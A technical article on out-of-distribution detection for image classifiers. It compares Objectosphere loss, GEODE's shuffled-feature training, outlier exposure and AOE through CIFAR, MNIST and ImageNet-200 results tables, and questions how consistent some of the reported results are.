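| Objectosphere | 76.8 | 2.2 | 35 |

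The length term added little here, probably because the network has only two features. With ten weight rows pointing in different directions in a plane, only the zero vector makes all ten logits equal. In a network with 1,024 features and ten classes, many long vectors also make the logits equal, so the length term can have a larger effect.

The detection results fit this account. The table gives the share of ID images that the network both accepts and classifies correctly when it wrongly accepts 1% of OOD images. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18 with 1,024 features, and its outliers came from half of CIFAR-100's broad categories.

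| Training | MNIST against Devanagari | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against the other half of CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7.8% | 46.0% | 23.4% |
| Extra class for outliers | 75.3% | 48.0% | 34.3% |
| Uniform target | 95.8% | 42.8% | 35.0% |
| Objectosphere | 96.6% | 50.7% | 36.0% |
| Objectosphere, MSP times length | – | 54.5% | 43.3% |

On SVHN, the uniform target alone did worse than ordinary training, but the full loss did better. Multiplying MSP by the feature norm improved results further on both CIFAR-10 tests, so the norm contained information that MSP lacked. In face recognition, *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) reports that the loss also reduced the overlap between the feature norms of known and unknown people.

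### Shuffled features instead of outlier images

Abrahao's GEODE method needs no outlier images. It shuffles each coordinate of the feature vectors in a training batch separately across the images. For example, swapping the second coordinates of (3, 0) and (0, 4) gives (3, 4) and (0, 0). Each value still comes from a real image, but shuffling breaks up the combinations of values that identify a class. The number of shuffled feature vectors is 5% of the batch size.

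The simplest way to use them is a uniform pull, which adds their average squared length to the loss:

uniform pull = average of ‖z‖² over the shuffled features

The aim is to give OOD inputs short features and therefore logits close to zero, which usually means a low MSP and a low energy score. Abrahao adds that the average shuffled feature equals the average over all classes, which favours no class under neural collapse.

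The objection to the uniform pull is that some shuffled features point almost the same way as a real class. Moving these to the origin could distort the region around that class, where nearest-neighbour distances matter. GEODE therefore gives each shuffled feature its own target length:

t = s² · α · r

Here s is the largest cosine between the shuffled feature and any class mean, r is the average length of ID features, and α is a constant. The loss adds (‖z‖ − t)² instead of ‖z‖², where t is the target length. With r = 10 and α = 0.2, a feature with s = 0.9 has a target length of 1.62, and one with s = 0.1 has a target length of 0.02. An optional ID margin penalises ID features shorter than r, much as the Objectosphere loss penalises those shorter than ξ.

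These are the changes in AUROC relative to ordinary training, in percentage points, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on near-OOD images:

| Training | MSP | Energy | k-nearest-neighbour | Norm and Euclidean distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform pull | +3.80 | +3.79 | −0.30 | "Broken" |
| GEODE, no ID margin | +1.39 | +2.25 | +0.47 | +0.82 |
| GEODE with ID margin | +2.27 | +4.72 | −1.60 | +1.55 |

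With the angle-dependent target, k-nearest-neighbour improves slightly instead of getting slightly worse, but MSP loses more than half of its improvement. The ID margin restores some of MSP's improvement and improves energy further, but causes a larger decline in k-nearest-neighbour. There is therefore a trade-off between logit-based and nearest-neighbour scores, though the declines are much smaller than the gains.

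The gains mostly disappear on other training sets. Each cell gives the AUROC with ordinary training, then with GEODE. Only the CIFAR-10 networks use the ID margin, because it harmed detection on CIFAR-100.

| Training set and OOD group | MSP | Energy | k-nearest-neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03% → 90.30% | 87.58% → 92.30% | 90.64% → 89.04% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 81.69% → 81.85% | 82.03% → 82.25% | 81.31% → 81.37% |
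| ImageNet-200, near | 83.34% → 82.28% | 82.50% → 81.56% | 80.40% → 80.59% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.13% → 89.15% | 90.86% → 89.79% | 93.05% → 92.07% |

On CIFAR-100, where both networks trained for 400 epochs, the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The uniform pull did not help either: MSP scored 79.02% with it and 80.27% on an ordinary network. Abrahao attributes the weaker results to less complete neural collapse with more classes. The CIFAR-10 comparison may also overstate GEODE's advantage, because the baseline's MSP and energy figures match, to the second decimal, those that Wan and colleagues report for 100 epochs, while GEODE trained for at least 200.

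GEODE combines well with real outliers. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure alone raised MSP to 94.91% and energy to 93.44%, but lowered k-nearest-neighbour from 90.64% to 88.93%. With GEODE added, MSP reached 95.02%, energy 95.28% and k-nearest-neighbour 94.79%.

### Why would shorter outliers ruin a norm score?

If training shortens OOD features and leaves ID features long, the feature norm should separate the two better. Euclidean distance should too, because a vector near the origin lies far from tight clusters of long vectors. Outlier training did create such a difference in length in the Objectosphere networks. However, Abrahao reports that the uniform pull destroys both scores, but gives no AUROCs for them.

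The shuffling may be part of the answer. It moves numbers from one vector to another without changing them, so the total squared length stays the same. In the example above, the squared lengths are 9 and 16 before shuffling and 25 and 0 afterwards. The gradient also flows through the shuffled values into the encoder. Averaged over random shuffles, the uniform pull is therefore identical to a penalty on the squared length of the ID features. Unlike a loss on real outlier images, it has no term that would shorten OOD features more than ID ones.

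That could explain why a norm score fails to improve, but not why it collapses. The paper's length measurements even point towards an improvement. ID features were on average 0.32 longer than those of CIFAR-100 images after ordinary training, 0.81 longer with the uniform pull and 1.04 longer with GEODE. AUROC could still fall if the lengths also became more spread out, but Abrahao describes the separation under the uniform pull as moderate.

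The reported lengths are also hard to reconcile with the published loss. Without the ID margin, GEODE's ID features had an average length of 5.80, only slightly below the 6.25 of ordinary training. At that length, the squared-length part of the loss is over 30, far more than the cross-entropy of a well-trained classifier. The network could greatly reduce the total loss by shortening every feature and enlarging W to compensate. The code may therefore differ from the formula, and the claim that the norm score fails needs replication before anyone relies on it.

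A similar doubt applies to Abrahao's results from reimplementing PFS, which uses real outliers and pushes their features into directions that no logit depends on. MSP reached 93.75% on CIFAR-10, but k-nearest-neighbour fell to 14.38%. Abrahao explains this with the theorem that if OOD features are at right angles to all ID features, their distance to an ID feature no longer depends on its class. But k-nearest-neighbour works as long as OOD features are farther from the training features than ID test features are, and vectors at right angles are far apart. A score well below chance would require ID test features to be even farther from their nearest training features, which the theorem does not show.

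### Outliers unlike those used in training

The choice of training outliers strongly affects how well the gains carry over to other kinds of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to training images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Outliers from a generative network raised MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while fine-tuning that network on real images raised it to 97.2%. Variety also mattered, since a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only outliers came from CIFAR-10's ten classes.

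Training on real outliers can help a classifier detect outliers that look different from them. The SVHN classifier detected emojis and letters better after training with natural photographs as outliers. But Dhamija and colleagues found that this transfer can work in only one direction. Training with letters as outliers helped a digit classifier detect CIFAR photographs, but training with the photographs did not help it detect letters. A network can tell photographs from digits by cues that don't distinguish letters from digits.

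Abrahao argues that outlier exposure works by adjusting the boundary around the ID classes, and tests this by training on subsets of the outliers. On CIFAR-10, training on the 13,035 outliers closest in angle to a class gave a near-OOD AUROC of 94.45%, about the same as the full set's 94.14%. The next closest group gave 93.99%. The more distant group gave 88.82%, but it had only 1,289 images, so its small size, as well as its distance, may explain the lower score.

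Average results can hide a complete failure to transfer. Abrahao separates the two near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 and gives MSP's AUROC on each:

| Training | Outliers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | None | 77.56% | 80.86% |
| Outlier exposure | Other ImageNet classes | 77.38% | 99.92% |
| Outlier exposure | Places365 scenes | 75.05% | 95.20% |
| GEODE | Shuffled features | 78.45% | 82.41% |

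When trained with ImageNet outliers, the network detects Tiny ImageNet almost perfectly but is no better at detecting CIFAR-10. The outliers contain none of the test classes, so the network may be recognising the style of the image collection. Outliers from Places365, a different collection, still raised the Tiny ImageNet figure by 14 points, so a shared source can't fully explain the improvement. Both collections contain larger photographs shrunk to CIFAR's size, which may leave traces that CIFAR-10 images lack, but the experiment doesn't test this.

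Training with Liu and colleagues' energy margins also helped more on some test sets than on others. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, it cut the energy score's FPR95 from 85.8% to 29.0% on SVHN, but only from 79.5% to 64.8% on resized LSUN scenes. A Mahalanobis score on the original network, which had no outlier training, had an FPR95 of 21.2% on those scenes.

Outlier exposure can make detection worse on far-OOD images. Wan and colleagues trained on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as outliers. MSP's AUROC rose from 83.3% to 84.5% on near-OOD images but fell from 90.1% to 88.2% on far-OOD ones. They attribute the drop to the uniform target, which ignores any similarity between an outlier and the known classes, such as a school bus's resemblance to a truck. Their method, AOE, replaces the uniform target with the network's own prediction, softened by a learned temperature.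 This raised far-OOD AUROC to 89.2%, still below the 90.1% from ordinary training.

AOE did better on CIFAR-100, where far-OOD AUROC was 77.8% with ordinary training, 81.4% with outlier exposure and 86.0% with AOE. But random soft labels, which don't reflect an outlier's similarity to any class, reached 84.1%. More than half of AOE's advantage over outlier exposure may therefore come from avoiding uniform targets rather than from information about the outlier in the new targets.
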